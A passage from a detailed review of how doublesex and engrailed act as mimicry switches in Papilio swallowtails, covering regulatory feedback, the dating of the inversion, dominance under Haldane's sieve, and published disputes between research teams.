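This pattern suggests positive feedback, in which the protein binds to its own gene and increases the gene's activity, so cells make more of the protein. The evidence is good but indirect. Mimetic wings contain much more of the protein, so some of the extra binding could be a result of the burst rather than its cause. The deletions also removed whole elements, which other transcription factors bind too. VanKuren and colleagues point out that the direct test would disrupt only the short sequences in the new elements where the doublesex protein binds.

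Positive feedback can make a gradual change in a gene's DNA have an abrupt effect. Let x be the amount of protein in a wing cell, and suppose that it changes at the rate

b + a·x²/(1 + x²) − x.

Here b is production that does not depend on the protein, a is the strength of the feedback, and the last term is the breakdown of the protein. The square comes from assuming that the protein works in pairs. Suppose that b is 0.1, the old elements give a feedback strength of 1, and each of four new elements adds 0.5. These values are invented for illustration. If the cell starts with no protein, the protein settles at the following levels.

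| New elements present | Feedback strength a | Final amount of protein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.75 |

The first three elements change the amount very little, and the fourth raises it about sixteenfold. An allele that lacks any one of the four stays at the low level, which is consistent with the experiment, where each single deletion removed the mimetic pattern. The equation ignores the end of the real burst, and the elements surely differ in strength. But the calculation shows how four elements could each be necessary without each controlling its own part of the wing.

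Feedback might also explain dominance. In an Hh female, protein from either allele can bind to the new elements, but only the mimetic allele has them, so only its activity would rise sharply. VanKuren and colleagues propose that a new switch allele with positive feedback could be dominant as soon as it appeared, which would help it through Haldane's sieve. This explanation is incomplete, because Clarke and Sheppard's crosses showed that dominance also depends on genes elsewhere in the genome.

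### From the burst to the finished pattern

Sheikh and colleagues report that the burst begins with doublesex protein spread evenly over the early pupal hindwing of mimetic *P. alphenor* females. The protein later becomes concentrated in the cells that will form the white patch's scales and the sockets that hold them. It never forms a pattern that matches the black, red and blue parts of the wing. It must therefore produce much of the wing pattern by changing the activity of other genes, whose activity already differs from one part of the wing to another.

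To find genes that *doublesex* controls directly, VanKuren and colleagues identified genes whose activity differs between mimetic and male-like females, then kept those where binding by the doublesex protein also differs in early pupal wings. This left 266 candidates. Several are transcription factors, including *engrailed*, *aristaless-1* and *midline*, so each can alter the activity of further genes. These three are not genetically linked to *doublesex*. Across the genome, stronger binding was associated with somewhat lower gene activity, so the protein probably represses many of its targets, although it increases its own production.

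Knockdowns of *midline* and *aristaless-1* gave the candidates some experimental support. In mimetic females, knocking down *midline* moved the boundary between red and white towards the wing's outer edge and disrupted the blue scales. Knocking down *aristaless-1* moved the boundary farther and removed almost all the blue scales. Neither knockdown had much effect on male-like patterns. With earlier experiments on *engrailed*, *prospero* and *rotund*, five direct targets now have a demonstrated role in the mimetic pattern. For most of the 266 candidates, the only evidence so far is that binding and gene activity differ together.

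Other experiments point to a similar division of labour in *P. polytes*. Iijima, Yoda and Fujiwara (2019) found in *The mimetic wing pattern of Papilio polytes butterflies* that the mimetic allele raises the activity of *Wnt1* and *Wnt6*, which encode signalling molecules that pass between cells and help to form the red and white areas of the mimetic wing. The allele also represses *abdominal-A*, which contributes to the male-like pattern. This helps to explain why reducing mimetic *doublesex* in the early knockdown experiments weakened the mimetic pattern and brought back the male-like one.

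After the burst, mimetic and male-like females remain different even though the doublesex protein does much less. VanKuren and colleagues compared the two kinds of female at about 15% and 35% of the way through the pupal period.

| Difference between mimetic and male-like females | Early pupa | Middle of the pupal stage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doublesex binding sites with different binding | 35.3% | 5.4% |
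| Share of regulatory elements that are open to different degrees | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Share of differently active genes with at least one such element | 5.6% | 40.8% |

At first, the morphs differ mainly in where the doublesex protein binds. Later they differ much more in which regulatory elements are open, at many genes that the protein no longer controls directly. The most likely explanation is a cascade in which the burst changes the activity of a limited set of genes, whose proteins then alter the activity of many others. The switch still has some role in the middle of the pupal stage, when the protein binds to 13 old elements of its own gene more strongly in females than in males. This binding may refine where the gene remains active.

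### How modifiers can act only in mimics

Fisher's theory required genes that improve the mimics without changing other females, but he could not say how a gene would do that. Direct control by *doublesex* offers a mechanism. If a mutation in a regulatory element of *aristaless-1* made the doublesex protein bind more strongly there, it would change the pattern in a mimetic female, whose early pupal wings contain a lot of the protein. A male-like female has little of the protein and would develop almost as before. The mutation's effect would therefore depend on which switch allele the butterfly has, even though the mutation is unlinked to the switch.

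Such a mutation does almost no harm to other females, so Turner's sieve does not stop it. The protein has many binding sites where such mutations could arise.

All *P. polytes* have tails, but in *P. alphenor* only the mimetic females do. VanKuren and colleagues conclude from the old crosses that the tail genes are unlinked to the switch. The size of the white patch and the pattern of the forewing vary in the same way. The researchers suspect that mutations in elements that the doublesex protein binds cause these differences, but they have not identified any of them.

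The knockdowns show that *midline* and *aristaless-1* are necessary for the mimetic pattern, and VanKuren and colleagues count such genes as modifiers. Fisher's theory also requires that new mutations in the modifiers spread because they improved the likeness, which the knockdowns do not show. A gene could be essential to the pattern simply because *doublesex* already controlled it when mimicry began. To confirm Fisher's account, researchers would have to find a changed element in a modifier, put the old version back and show that the butterfly becomes a worse mimic.

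### Do neighbouring genes belong to the supergene?

Komata, Kajitani and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic architecture and functional unit of mimicry supergene*, describe the mimicry region as a supergene that includes *doublesex*. Biologists disagree about whether the genes near *doublesex* also contribute to mimicry. The inversion contains *U3X*, a gene found only in the mimetic allele, whose RNA does not code for a protein. It also contains the beginning of *UXT*, which helps regulate other genes. The genes *prospero* and *sir2* lie just outside the inversion.

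Knockdowns in *P. polytes* from Okinawa suggested that all four neighbours affect the mimetic pattern. Reducing *U3X* enlarged some of the pale and red spots and lowered the activity of the mimetic *doublesex* allele. Reducing *UXT* flattened the pale patch and weakened the red spots, making both more like those of a non-mimetic female. Disabling *UXT* with CRISPR caused similar changes in some mosaic females. Knockdown of *sir2* also flattened the pale patch, while knockdown of *prospero* had only a subtle effect. The researchers concluded that the working supergene extends beyond the inversion, with *doublesex* as the switch and *UXT* and *sir2* as modifiers.

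In *P. alphenor*, however, VanKuren and colleagues saw no change in the wing after deleting the element at the start of *U3X*. They take this as a sign that *U3X* affects the wing pattern in *P. polytes* but not in *P. alphenor*. They may be right, since modifiers can evolve quickly, but the experiments also used different methods. The *P. polytes* team reduced the gene's RNA, while VanKuren and colleagues deleted DNA that should be necessary for making it. The fall in *U3X* RNA in the *P. polytes* experiment was not statistically significant, which weakens the case that it caused the altered spots. Doing the same experiment in both species would help settle this.

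Even if the *P. polytes* results are right, they do not show that the supergene consists of several pattern genes. A gene can be necessary for the mimetic pattern without contributing to the difference between the morphs. For example, the protein-coding part of *UXT* is the same in both alleles. For the older definition of a supergene to apply, the mimetic allele would need its own working version of at least one neighbouring gene. *U3X* is the best candidate because the ancestral allele lacks it, but experiments on it have given conflicting results.

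The case for several functional elements within *doublesex* is much stronger. One inversion contains four new elements, each necessary for the mimetic pattern. The mimicry region is therefore a supergene under the broader definition, but not the row of separate pattern genes that Clarke and Sheppard imagined, because deleting any one of the four elements altered the whole pattern.

### Which change came first?

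VanKuren and colleagues suggest that one or more new elements first caused a burst of *doublesex* activity that started a mimetic pattern, and that further elements then refined its timing and location. An inversion would have become useful once the elements depended on one another, because they lie across about 150,000 DNA letters, and recombination in butterflies usually breaks up associations between variants more than about 10,000 letters apart.

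The order remains a hypothesis because *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* both inherited the inversion and all six elements from their common ancestor. No intermediate stage survives in either species to show which came first.

The deletions also make a gradual history harder to explain. If three of the four necessary elements are not enough to produce a mimetic pattern today, it is not obvious how the first one alone could have produced a pattern for selection to favour. One possibility is that, in an early version of the allele, a single element caused enough *doublesex* activity for a crude likeness, and later changes elsewhere in the allele made the newer elements necessary too.

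Alternatively, the first few elements may have had little effect and become common by chance, or they may have arrived together in one larger rearrangement. The pattern would then have appeared when the last necessary element arrived, as in the last row of the feedback table, so mimicry would have begun abruptly even though it needed several changes to the DNA.

Experiments could distinguish these histories. VanKuren and colleagues propose deleting the elements in combinations, or inserting mimetic elements into the ancestral allele. The second approach is closer to how the mimetic allele evolved. If one inserted element produced even a rough mimetic pattern, Fisher's first step would be plausible. If only the full set had an effect, it would be much less likely that each element brought an immediate improvement.

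Even a very large burst of *doublesex* might not be enough by itself. VanKuren and colleagues say it remains unclear whether one would produce even a rudimentary mimic. One reason to think a burst could be enough is that the protein also binds to *engrailed* and *aristaless-1* in male-like females, so these connections probably existed before mimicry did. A burst could then have acted on pattern genes that the protein already bound, much as Goldschmidt expected a mutation to redirect an existing pathway.

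Butterflies without the mimetic allele also seem able to develop part of the mimetic pattern. *Phenotypic Plasticity of the Mimetic Swallowtail Butterfly Papilio polytes* reports that after cold and heat shocks, some males and male-like females developed patterns that partly resembled those of mimetic females. Male-like females changed more often than males or mimetic females did. This suggests that a modest change in development could produce a crude mimic. But the experiment did not test whether *doublesex* caused the altered patterns, and a partial likeness may not deter a bird.

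## When and in what order did the doublesex alleles of Papilio polytes arise?

Researchers have compared the *doublesex* region of *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* with that of related species to find out when the inversion arose. In *P. ambrax*, from New Guinea and north-eastern Australia, and *P. phestus*, from the Solomon Islands, all females are mimetic. *P. protenor*, a more distant relative from Asia, has no mimetic form.

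### Two family trees that disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared the genomes of 61 butterflies from this group and built two family trees. They based one on about 40 million variable positions from across the whole genome. In that tree, butterflies of the same species grouped together, and the order of branching followed geography, from mainland Asia across the islands to Australia. *P. alphenor* was more closely related to *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus* than to *P. polytes*.

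The other tree was built from only the *doublesex* inversion. It had two main branches, one with all the non-mimetic alleles and one with all the mimetic alleles, whatever species they came from. A mimetic allele from the Philippines is therefore more closely related to one from the Solomon Islands than to a non-mimetic allele in the same butterfly.

An old polymorphism would produce this disagreement. If an ancestral population had both alleles and passed both to its descendant species, then the mimetic alleles in different species trace back to one mimetic allele in that population. A mimetic and a non-mimetic allele share an older ancestor, from before the two became distinct. A tree of this region therefore groups butterflies by wing pattern, while a tree of the whole genome groups them by species.

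Introgression, the entry of DNA from one species into another through hybridisation, is an unlikely explanation for why the alleles group by pattern. Within the mimetic branch, the alleles are related in the same order as the species that carry them, and Zhang and colleagues found little sign of gene flow between those species. Separate origins are even less likely, because the inversion starts and ends at the same points in *P. ambrax*, *P. phestus* and mimetic *P. alphenor*.

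The mimetic alleles of *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* look considerably younger than the non-mimetic alleles, which separated about 1.7 million years ago on Zhang and colleagues' timescale, roughly when the species did. This difference seemed to favour introgression, but the team proposes that all the mimetic alleles descend from one inverted chromosome that existed shortly before the species split. They therefore had almost no differences among themselves then, while the non-mimetic alleles had already accumulated many. The team's simulation of a mimetic lineage founded by one chromosome reproduced the lower divergence without any hybridisation.

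### How two species lost the male-like female

Zhang and colleagues estimate that *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* have kept both mimetic and non-mimetic alleles for about two million years. The ancestor of *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus* lost the non-mimetic allele, probably after separating from *P. alphenor* some 700,000 years ago. The females of these two species all look alike, and unlike the males, but this stage of mimicry followed an earlier one with several female morphs.

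To investigate how the non-mimetic allele disappeared, the team simulated populations in which each morph does better when rare. Let F be the share of butterflies with the mimetic pattern, z the strength of the advantage of rarity, and a the extra benefit of mimicry. The fitnesses are

mimics: a(1 − zF)

non-mimics: 1 − z(1 − F).

With z = 0.25 and a = 1.25, mimics and non-mimics are equally fit when 89% of butterflies are mimics, so selection keeps both. If a is above about 1.33, mimics are fitter at every frequency and the non-mimetic allele eventually disappears. This takes a long time because the allele is recessive, so once it is rare, nearly all its copies are in butterflies that also have a mimetic allele, where selection cannot act on them. With a = 1.5, about 2% of chromosomes would still carry it after 400 generations, the length of the team's simulations. Chance can easily remove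 those last copies only if the population is small.

In the simulations, a benefit to mimics and a small population together usually removed the non-mimetic allele, but neither was enough by itself. The genomes of *P. ambrax* and *P. phestus* show signs of a long history of small populations, which makes this explanation plausible, although the simulations cannot show that it is what happened.

### Differences that came along for the ride

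Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the many differences between the mimetic and non-mimetic alleles are hitchhikers rather than steps towards better mimicry. Hitchhikers are variants that spread only because they were on the same chromosome as something useful. The chromosome that became inverted already had its own harmless variants. After the inversion, recombination could no longer separate them from the mimetic allele, so every copy of the allele inherited them all.

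The team tested this with the protein-coding part of *doublesex*, where some DNA changes alter the protein and others are silent. If selection had repeatedly improved the mimetic protein, the differences that all mimetic alleles share should include an excess of protein-altering changes. The team found no significant excess. Both kinds of change were more common on the mimetic allele than on the non-mimetic one, as expected from hitchhiking.

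The researchers then simulated a population of *doublesex* genes in which selection removes most protein changes. They picked one copy at random to found a new lineage, let it spread quickly, and kept the same selection on the protein. This produced numbers of shared and variable differences similar to those in real mimetic alleles. Hitchhiking is therefore enough to explain the overall pattern, but a few of the mutations could still be useful. Those mutations could lie outside the protein-coding part of the gene, where the new regulatory elements are.

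Hitchhiking may also help explain why the non-mimetic allele survives in *P. polytes*. Some of the mutations that hitchhiked with the mimetic allele could be harmful, and later experiments found that this allele reduces survival and reproduction. The team's own test did not support the older explanation, that mimics are more conspicuous. They photographed butterflies against leaf litter, modelled how a bird would see them, and found that mimetic and male-like females were equally noticeable. The test did not cover butterflies in flight, when a bright pattern might matter more.

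### Two million years or more than four?

A second team, which had bred *P. polytes* in India, reached a much older date. *Evolution of novel mimicry polymorphisms through Haldane’s sieve and rare recombination* (Deshmukh, Baral and colleagues, 2024) divides what was previously called *P. polytes* into three species: *P. polytes* on the Asian mainland, *P. javanus* mainly on Java and neighbouring islands, and *P. alphenor* in the Philippines. *Reproductive Barriers and Genomic Hotspots of Adaptation During Allopatric Species Divergence* (Deshmukh, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a study of 82 genomes, supports this division. In mating and hybridisation experiments, the butterflies strongly preferred partners of their own species, and barriers after mating also hindered successful hybridisation.

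The two teams agree that the inversion probably arose after the group separated from *P. protenor* and before the group's own first split, because *P. protenor* lacks it and all the other species have it. They disagree about how long ago those splits happened.

| Event | Zhang and colleagues (million years ago) | Deshmukh and colleagues, 2024 (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Group separates from *P. protenor* | 2.0 | 9.58 (range 7.08–12.04) |
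| First split within the group | about 1.7 | 4.21 (range 2.77–5.76) |
| Inversion arises | about 2 | between 9.58 and 4.21 |
| *romulus* morph arises | no estimate | less than 0.45 (range 0.15–0.82) |

Zhang and colleagues converted DNA differences into years by assuming three mutations per billion DNA letters per generation and four generations a year. Under those assumptions, two lineages that separated two million years (eight million generations) ago would differ at about 2 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) × (8 × 10⁶) = 4.8% of positions. The dates depend directly on both assumptions. Getting 9.58 million years from the same differences would require either a generation of 1.2 years instead of three months, which is hard to believe of a butterfly that breeds several times a year, or a mutation rate about a fifth of the assumed one. The team calibrated its dates for *doublesex* with its own estimate for the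 split from *P. protenor*, so they are not an independent check.

Deshmukh and colleagues instead used a tree of many swallowtails, based on six genetic markers. They set limits on the ages of 13 branching points, three directly from fossils and ten from an earlier dated tree. This avoids assuming a generation time, but any errors in the earlier tree would carry over into theirs. Four of the six markers are mitochondrial. Mitochondrial DNA is inherited as a unit from the mother, so those four share one history and are weaker evidence than four independent markers.

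The methods also date slightly different events. Zhang and colleagues estimated when populations separated, allowing for variation that already existed in their ancestor. A tree built directly from the markers dates the common ancestor of the gene copies, which is usually older than the split between the species. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not a fivefold difference. Changing the mutation rate alone would not reconcile the two timescales, because the estimates differ by unequal factors, 4.8 for the older split and 2.5 for the younger one.

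On either timescale, the inversion is older than all the species that now carry it. The first mimetic pattern may be even older if new regulatory elements came before the inversion, as VanKuren and colleagues suggest.

### The newest allele is the most dominant

The *romulus* morph occurs only in *P. polytes*, and its model, *Pachliopta hector*, lives only in South Asia. Deshmukh and colleagues estimate that *P. hector* separated from its closest relative about 450,000 years ago, and they infer that *romulus* evolved only after its model existed. This date is indirect because it comes from the model's history, not the *romulus* allele's. The *romulus* and *polytes* alleles differ so much that the team has to assume exceptionally fast evolution, helped by hitchhiking. An older split between the alleles would also explain the differences, although the team reports that its *doublesex* trees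 are consistent with the proposed order.

Fryer had explained *romulus* by a second factor that modified *polytes* females. Deshmukh and colleagues mapped the *romulus* pattern in a family of 426 offspring, sequencing 50 *romulus* and 50 *cyrus* daughters. All 20 DNA sites associated with the pattern lay in the *doublesex* region. The ends of the inversion are also identical in the *romulus* and *polytes* alleles, so *romulus* is better explained by a third *doublesex* allele, descended from the same inverted chromosome as the *polytes* allele.

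Further crosses showed that a female with a *romulus* allele looks like *romulus* whatever her other allele is, and a female with one *polytes* and one *cyrus* allele looks like *polytes*. Younger alleles are therefore dominant to older ones, with *cyrus* the oldest and *romulus* the youngest.

Deshmukh and colleagues explain this by Haldane's sieve. A new allele begins as a single copy, so every butterfly that inherits it at first has a different allele on the partner chromosome. If the new allele is recessive, it has no effect on the wing, and chance will probably eliminate it before any butterfly inherits two copies. In a large population, the probability that a new beneficial allele becomes established is roughly

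2 × h × s.

Here s is the advantage of a butterfly with two copies of the allele, and h (a number, not the allele h) is the fraction of that advantage that one copy provides. If s is 0.1, a fully dominant mutation (h = 1) has a 0.2 probability of becoming established, so it would need to arise about five times, on average, before it succeeded. If one copy provides only a twentieth of the advantage (h = 0.05), the probability is 0.01, and the mutation would need to arise about a hundred times. If only females benefit, both probabilities are about half as large, but the dominant mutation is still 20 times more likely to become established.

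The sieve explains dominance over *cyrus* well, but it explains the dominance of *romulus* over *polytes* less well. If a new *romulus* allele were dominant to *cyrus* but recessive to *polytes*, and 30% of chromosomes carried *polytes*, the new pattern would still appear in about 70% of females that inherited the allele. Its chance of becoming established would fall only from 0.2 to 0.14. Three alleles also provide only a weak test of the theory. If all six possible orders of dominance were equally likely, the observed order would occur by chance one time in six.

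The sieve also works only if the alleles were dominant early on, but dominance can evolve later through modifiers, as Clarke and Sheppard's *P. dardanus* crosses suggested. Deshmukh and colleagues report that dominance in *P. polytes* does not break down in crosses with sister species, which suggests that it depends mostly on the allele itself. But those sister species all descend from mimetic ancestors and may have inherited the same modifiers. A cross with *P. protenor*, which has probably never had the allele, would be a better test if the hybrids survived.

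### What the reviewers questioned

eLife posted the 2024 study with two anonymous reviews and a provisional reply. Both reviewers found the order of origin and the dominance results convincing. Their main doubts were about the tests for selection and the *theseus* morph. eLife marks this version as not revised, and the title and abstract were unchanged when Kunte (2025), who leads the research group, deposited the underlying data in April 2025.

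The team had searched for selective sweeps, in which a beneficial allele spreads so fast that nearby variants spread with it, leaving unusually little variation in that region. *Doublesex* was the only gene with signs of a sweep in all five mimetic species, and it showed none in *P. protenor*. The team took this as support for Haldane's sieve, which predicts that successful new alleles spread quickly.

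One reviewer objected that the team had tested each species as a whole. To find out whether a new morph spread quickly, the reviewer argued, the team should have tested each morph's allele separately and checked whether the youngest had the strongest signal of a sweep. The reviewer also pointed out that these signals disappear after about as many generations as there are breeding individuals in the population, which is about 750,000 years for three million butterflies with four generations a year. The inversion is older than that on either team's timescale, so the signals probably come from later changes, such as improvements in the mimicry.

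Deshmukh and co-authors replied that they had too few samples of some morphs to test them separately. They agreed that the signals are undated and could come from either the origin of mimicry or its later refinement. The sweeps are therefore evidence that selection has acted on *doublesex*, but they add little to the case for Haldane's sieve. Testing the *romulus* allele separately could add more, because that allele may be young enough to still show signs of its original spread.

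### Did theseus arise more than once?

The dark *theseus* females, which usually lack the white hindwing patch, live in both Indonesia and the Philippines. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the morph evolved separately in each place. They found 110 DNA variants specific to *theseus* in Indonesia and 107 in the Philippines, with none in common. If *theseus* had arisen once, the two populations should share at least the variant that causes it, provided that variant lies within the inversion.

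Deshmukh and colleagues object that the Indonesian *theseus* females belong to *P. javanus*, while the Japanese butterfly used for comparison belongs to *P. polytes*, so the supposed *theseus* variants might only distinguish the two species. They found no difference between the coding sequences of the *theseus* and *polytes* alleles, and suggest that *theseus* arose once, in a common ancestor.

This objection weakens the earlier conclusion but does not refute it. Zhang and colleagues also compared the Indonesian *theseus* alleles with a *polytes* allele from Timor, and their Philippine comparison was entirely within *P. alphenor*. But they had only one Indonesian *polytes* allele and two Philippine *theseus* alleles, so many of the variants could be specific to one locality or individual. The matching coding sequences don't settle the question either, since both teams suspect that the cause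 lies outside the coding sequence.

One reviewer also objected that the 2024 study seemed to include only one *theseus* sequence and to define the morph differently from Clarke and Sheppard. Deshmukh and co-authors answered that they had analysed ten *theseus* butterflies, nine of them from the earlier study, but did not address the definition. The other reviewer noted that nobody knows whether *polytes* or *theseus* came first, so this pair is not a test of Haldane's sieve. Deshmukh and co-authors accepted that the order is unknown, but they still count *theseus* as consistent with the sieve because it is dominant to *cyrus*.

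In one of Clarke and Sheppard's families, *polytes* and *theseus* were inherited as alternatives at the mimicry region, so at least part of the difference between them is probably there. Sequencing many females of both morphs from the same island would exclude differences between species and show whether one variant always accompanies the dark pattern.

### A butterfly with a wing pair from each morph

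Deshmukh and colleagues also found females with forewings like *romulus* and hindwings like *polytes*. This form occurs in the wild, and Clarke and Sheppard had seen it too. Deshmukh and colleagues bred it for more than five generations, which showed that it is fertile and the combination is inherited.

Sequencing two of these females revealed a hybrid *doublesex* allele. The sequences compared here have five exons, the parts of a gene that remain in its finished RNA copy. In both females, the hybrid allele had *romulus* variants in exon 1 and *polytes* variants in exons 2 to 5. The team infers that an ancestor with one allele of each kind had a crossover in the roughly 35,000 DNA letters between exons 1 and 2. Both alleles have the inversion, so it did not prevent the crossover.

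The hybrid allele shows that a crossover can separate the forewing difference between *romulus* and *polytes* from the hindwing difference, even though both map to the region of a single gene. Breeders lacked this kind of evidence when they argued about supergenes. Exon 1 itself may not change the forewing, because the crossover also moved the DNA around it, which may contain regulatory elements.

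Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could supply new morphs. This morph resembles no known distasteful butterfly, so it is probably worse protected than either parent morph. It could become useful where a suitable model lives, but nobody has shown that any established morph of *P. polytes* began this way. The opposite combination, with *polytes* forewings and *romulus* hindwings, has never been found in the wild or in the laboratory.

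## Which gene controls mimicry in Papilio dardanus?

The switch in *P. dardanus* is a gene other than *doublesex*, and most of the evidence points to *engrailed*. The mimicry region, H, contains *engrailed* and a neighbouring gene, *invected*. Both encode transcription factors, and they arose by duplication of a single older gene and still have similar functions. In *P. alphenor*, *engrailed* is one of the genes that *doublesex* controls, so *engrailed* may be the switch in one swallowtail and help to produce the pattern in the other.

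### Many female morphs and one male pattern

Thompson, Timmermans and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary genetics of highly divergent alleles of the mimicry locus*, report at least 14 female morphs. Not every pattern has its own allele. For example, a female with one *planemoides* allele and one *trophonius* allele looks much like a third morph, *poultoni*.

On Madagascar and the Comoro Islands, all females look like males and none are mimics. Timmermans, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Independent evolution of sexual dimorphism and female-limited mimicry in swallowtail butterflies*, take this to be the ancestral state of the species. In their family tree, built from 3,964 stretches of DNA, the Madagascan butterflies were the first branch within *P. dardanus*, and the species' closest relative was *P. constantinus*, whose sexes also look alike. The simplest history is therefore that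 the sexes were alike at first and mainland females later became mimics. The male-like pattern is also recessive to most mimetic ones, as expected of the oldest allele under Haldane's sieve. A tree from mitochondrial DNA did not settle where the Madagascan butterflies belong.

Male-like females also occur in some mainland populations, such as Ethiopia's, but they may have a different origin. The 2017 team suggests that a mutation there disabled whatever normally suppresses the male pattern in females. The gene responsible could be separate from H, and the team's best guess, based on other insects, is *doublesex*. If so, *doublesex* would restrict mimicry to females in this species without determining which morph a female becomes.

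### How crosses narrowed the region to 24 genes

Earlier crosses had placed H near *invected*, in a stretch of perhaps three million DNA letters. In *Comparative genomics of the mimicry switch in Papilio dardanus* (2014), Timmermans, Baxter and colleagues sequenced long overlapping pieces of DNA from Kenyan butterflies to see what lay around the two genes. They then tested seven new markers in a family from a cross between the morphs *cenea* and *hippocoonides*.

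In two of the offspring, a crossover had separated the wing pattern from a marker about 13,000 DNA letters beyond the start of *invected*. This excluded five candidate genes on that side. On the other side, every marker except a distant one was always inherited with the pattern. The remaining region was less than 500,000 letters long and contained 24 genes.

Several of those genes could plausibly affect colour. One resembles a silk moth gene that determines cocoon colour, and another, *orange*, helps make red and orange pigments. The crosses alone could not rule out a row of separate pattern genes like the one Clarke and Sheppard had imagined.

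The order of the genes was more informative. It is largely the same in *P. dardanus*, the silk moth and *Heliconius melpomene*. If selection had built H by bringing pattern genes together from other chromosomes, some of those genes should lie elsewhere in the other two species. Instead, the genes were neighbours long before *P. dardanus* had mimetic females, which agrees with the Charlesworths' argument that selection could not easily gather such genes. The comparison would miss a very short piece of regulatory DNA that had moved in from elsewhere, but it makes the old idea that whole genes were brought together unlikely.

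### Which variants go with which morph

To narrow the search further, Timmermans and colleagues sequenced 12 gene fragments from the region, and four from elsewhere in the genome, in 97 butterflies. They then looked for single-letter variants that occurred with particular morphs.

Dominance limits which morphs this test can compare. A variant that causes one morph should be absent from every morph recessive to it, because a female with the variant would not look like them. But a more dominant morph can carry the variant, because its own allele hides the variant's effect. The team therefore compared each morph only with those recessive to it.

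| Morph, from most recessive to most dominant | Variants that accompany it |
|---|---|
| *hippocoonides* | None (the baseline for the other comparisons) |
| *cenea* | Variants in the first exon of *engrailed*, more common in this morph but not found in every female |
| *lamborni* | An eight-letter deletion in *engrailed*, and variants in *invected* and two genes beside it |
| *planemoides* | Variants in *engrailed*, found in all five females |
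| *poultoni* | Variants centred on the first exon of *engrailed*, found in nearly all females |

*Engrailed* is the only gene with variants associated with each of the four morphs tested. One *poultoni* female also had the *planemoides* variants, and two *poultoni* females had the *lamborni* variants, as expected if they carried those alleles without showing the corresponding wing patterns.

The deletion in *lamborni* was surprising because the embryo needs *engrailed*. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, so losing eight letters garbles everything after the gap. But *lamborni* has a spare copy of the gene: the team found two intact versions alongside the broken one, whereas a butterfly normally has at most two versions in total. A long piece of chromosome containing *engrailed*, *invected* and some neighbouring genes has been duplicated, so variants on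 the extra piece occur with the morph whether or not they affect the wing. The duplication might change the activity of the intact *engrailed* gene, or it might do nothing and persist because it is next to a variant that affects the wing.

In the other morphs, variants in different genes were only loosely associated with one another. Recombination has therefore separated neighbouring genes many times without breaking up the morphs. This is much easier to explain if the important differences are all in or near *engrailed* than if each morph needs its own versions of several genes. The 2014 team noted, however, that it had sampled only short protein-coding fragments and could have missed rearrangements in the regulatory DNA between them.

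### Altered proteins or altered regulation?

Thompson and colleagues examined the alleles of two dominant morphs by working out which variants in the first part of *engrailed* lay together on the same chromosome and building a tree of the resulting sequences. Eight of nine *poultoni* females had one of two nearly identical sequences, and all six *planemoides* females shared another. Both groups of sequences were at the ends of unusually long branches, far from the species' other alleles.

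The divergent alleles probably evolved within *P. dardanus*, although the species sometimes interbreeds with other swallowtails and could have acquired them that way. When Thompson and colleagues compared the alleles with the same part of the gene from 29 other species, all the *P. dardanus* alleles grouped together.

Much of the divergence in *engrailed* alters the protein, whereas every variant found in *invected* within *P. dardanus* was silent. One change in the *planemoides* allele is in a short, highly conserved part of the protein that normally binds Groucho, a protein that helps it reduce the activity of other genes. The change may weaken that binding, but nobody has tested this.

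The team also examined a South African population that has neither of the two divergent alleles. If most protein changes had no effect on survival, they should make up a similar share of the differences within a species and between species. But 15 of the 31 variants within the population alter the protein, compared with 4 of the 25 consistent differences between the population and *Papilio rex*. The excess within the population suggests that selection has kept several versions of *engrailed* there for a long time, as expected if they produce different morphs. Slightly harmful changes that selection has not yet removed could cause a similar excess.

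Comparing populations helps separate these explanations. The 2017 team found the excess in Kenya, where several mimetic morphs coexist, but not in Ghana, where nearly all females belong to one mimetic morph, or on Madagascar, where none are mimetic. That fits selection for several morphs. But the team had 67 butterflies from Kenya and only 13 each from Ghana and Madagascar, so it was much less likely to detect an excess in the two smaller samples.

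None of this shows that the altered protein changes the wing. Thompson and colleagues consider whether selection favoured the protein changes themselves or whether they hitchhiked with a useful mutation nearby, perhaps a regulatory one. The *planemoides* and *poultoni* alleles share some changes, which could mean that selection favoured the same protein twice or that the alleles have a common ancestor. In their discussion, Thompson and colleagues lean towards repeated selection because, they say, all the shared changes alter the protein. However, their results list three that do and two that are silent, and selection on the protein would not explain the silent ones. A statistical test also could not rule out a common ancestor.

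Hitchhiking is plausible because dominance can shelter harmful mutations. Suppose a dominant allele is on 5% of chromosomes. About 10% of females then show its pattern, but only about one in 40 of these has two copies. The rest have an ordinary *engrailed* gene on the partner chromosome, which can make up for a defect in the mimetic one. If a recessive allele produced a pattern in 10% of females, all of them would have two copies and lack this protection. This would explain why the most damaged-looking proteins are in dominant morphs.

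The recessive morphs provide the best reason to suspect regulation. *Cenea* and *hippocoonides* females look different, yet no variant in the sampled parts of the *engrailed* protein consistently distinguishes them. The genetic difference between them is probably in the DNA that controls the gene.

### An inversion in cenea

Whole-genome sequencing later revealed a candidate there. In *Mimicry diversification in Papilio dardanus via a genomic inversion* (2020), Timmermans, Srivathsan and colleagues assembled a draft genome of the species and sequenced butterflies of three morphs. The morphs differed unusually strongly in the regulatory region of *engrailed*, where *cenea* has an inversion of about 40,000 DNA letters. *Hippocoonides* lacks the inversion, as do the non-mimetic populations, which have the ancestral orientation.

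This is consistent with the crossovers in the 2014 family, even though one parent was from the *cenea* line. Those crossovers were on the far side of *invected*, well away from the regulatory region of *engrailed*.

Timmermans and colleagues say that the inversion's role in producing the *cenea* pattern is unknown. They propose that it prevents recombination, which allows different alleles to spread and coexist without breaking up. It could also have changed the pattern directly, by moving regulatory elements closer to or farther from *engrailed*. Or it could have arisen in an allele that already produced *cenea*.

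*Hippocoonides* is a mimic and lacks the inversion, so a mimetic pattern in this species does not depend on having one. It is less clear whether different morphs can stay distinct without one. When a butterfly carries both a *cenea* and a *hippocoonides* allele, an inversion in either is enough to suppress recombination between them, so *hippocoonides* may benefit from the inversion in *cenea*. Two morphs that live together and both lack any rearrangement would be better evidence. *Planemoides* and *hippocoonides* may be such a pair, since the 2014 study found no rearrangement in either, but it could have missed a small one.

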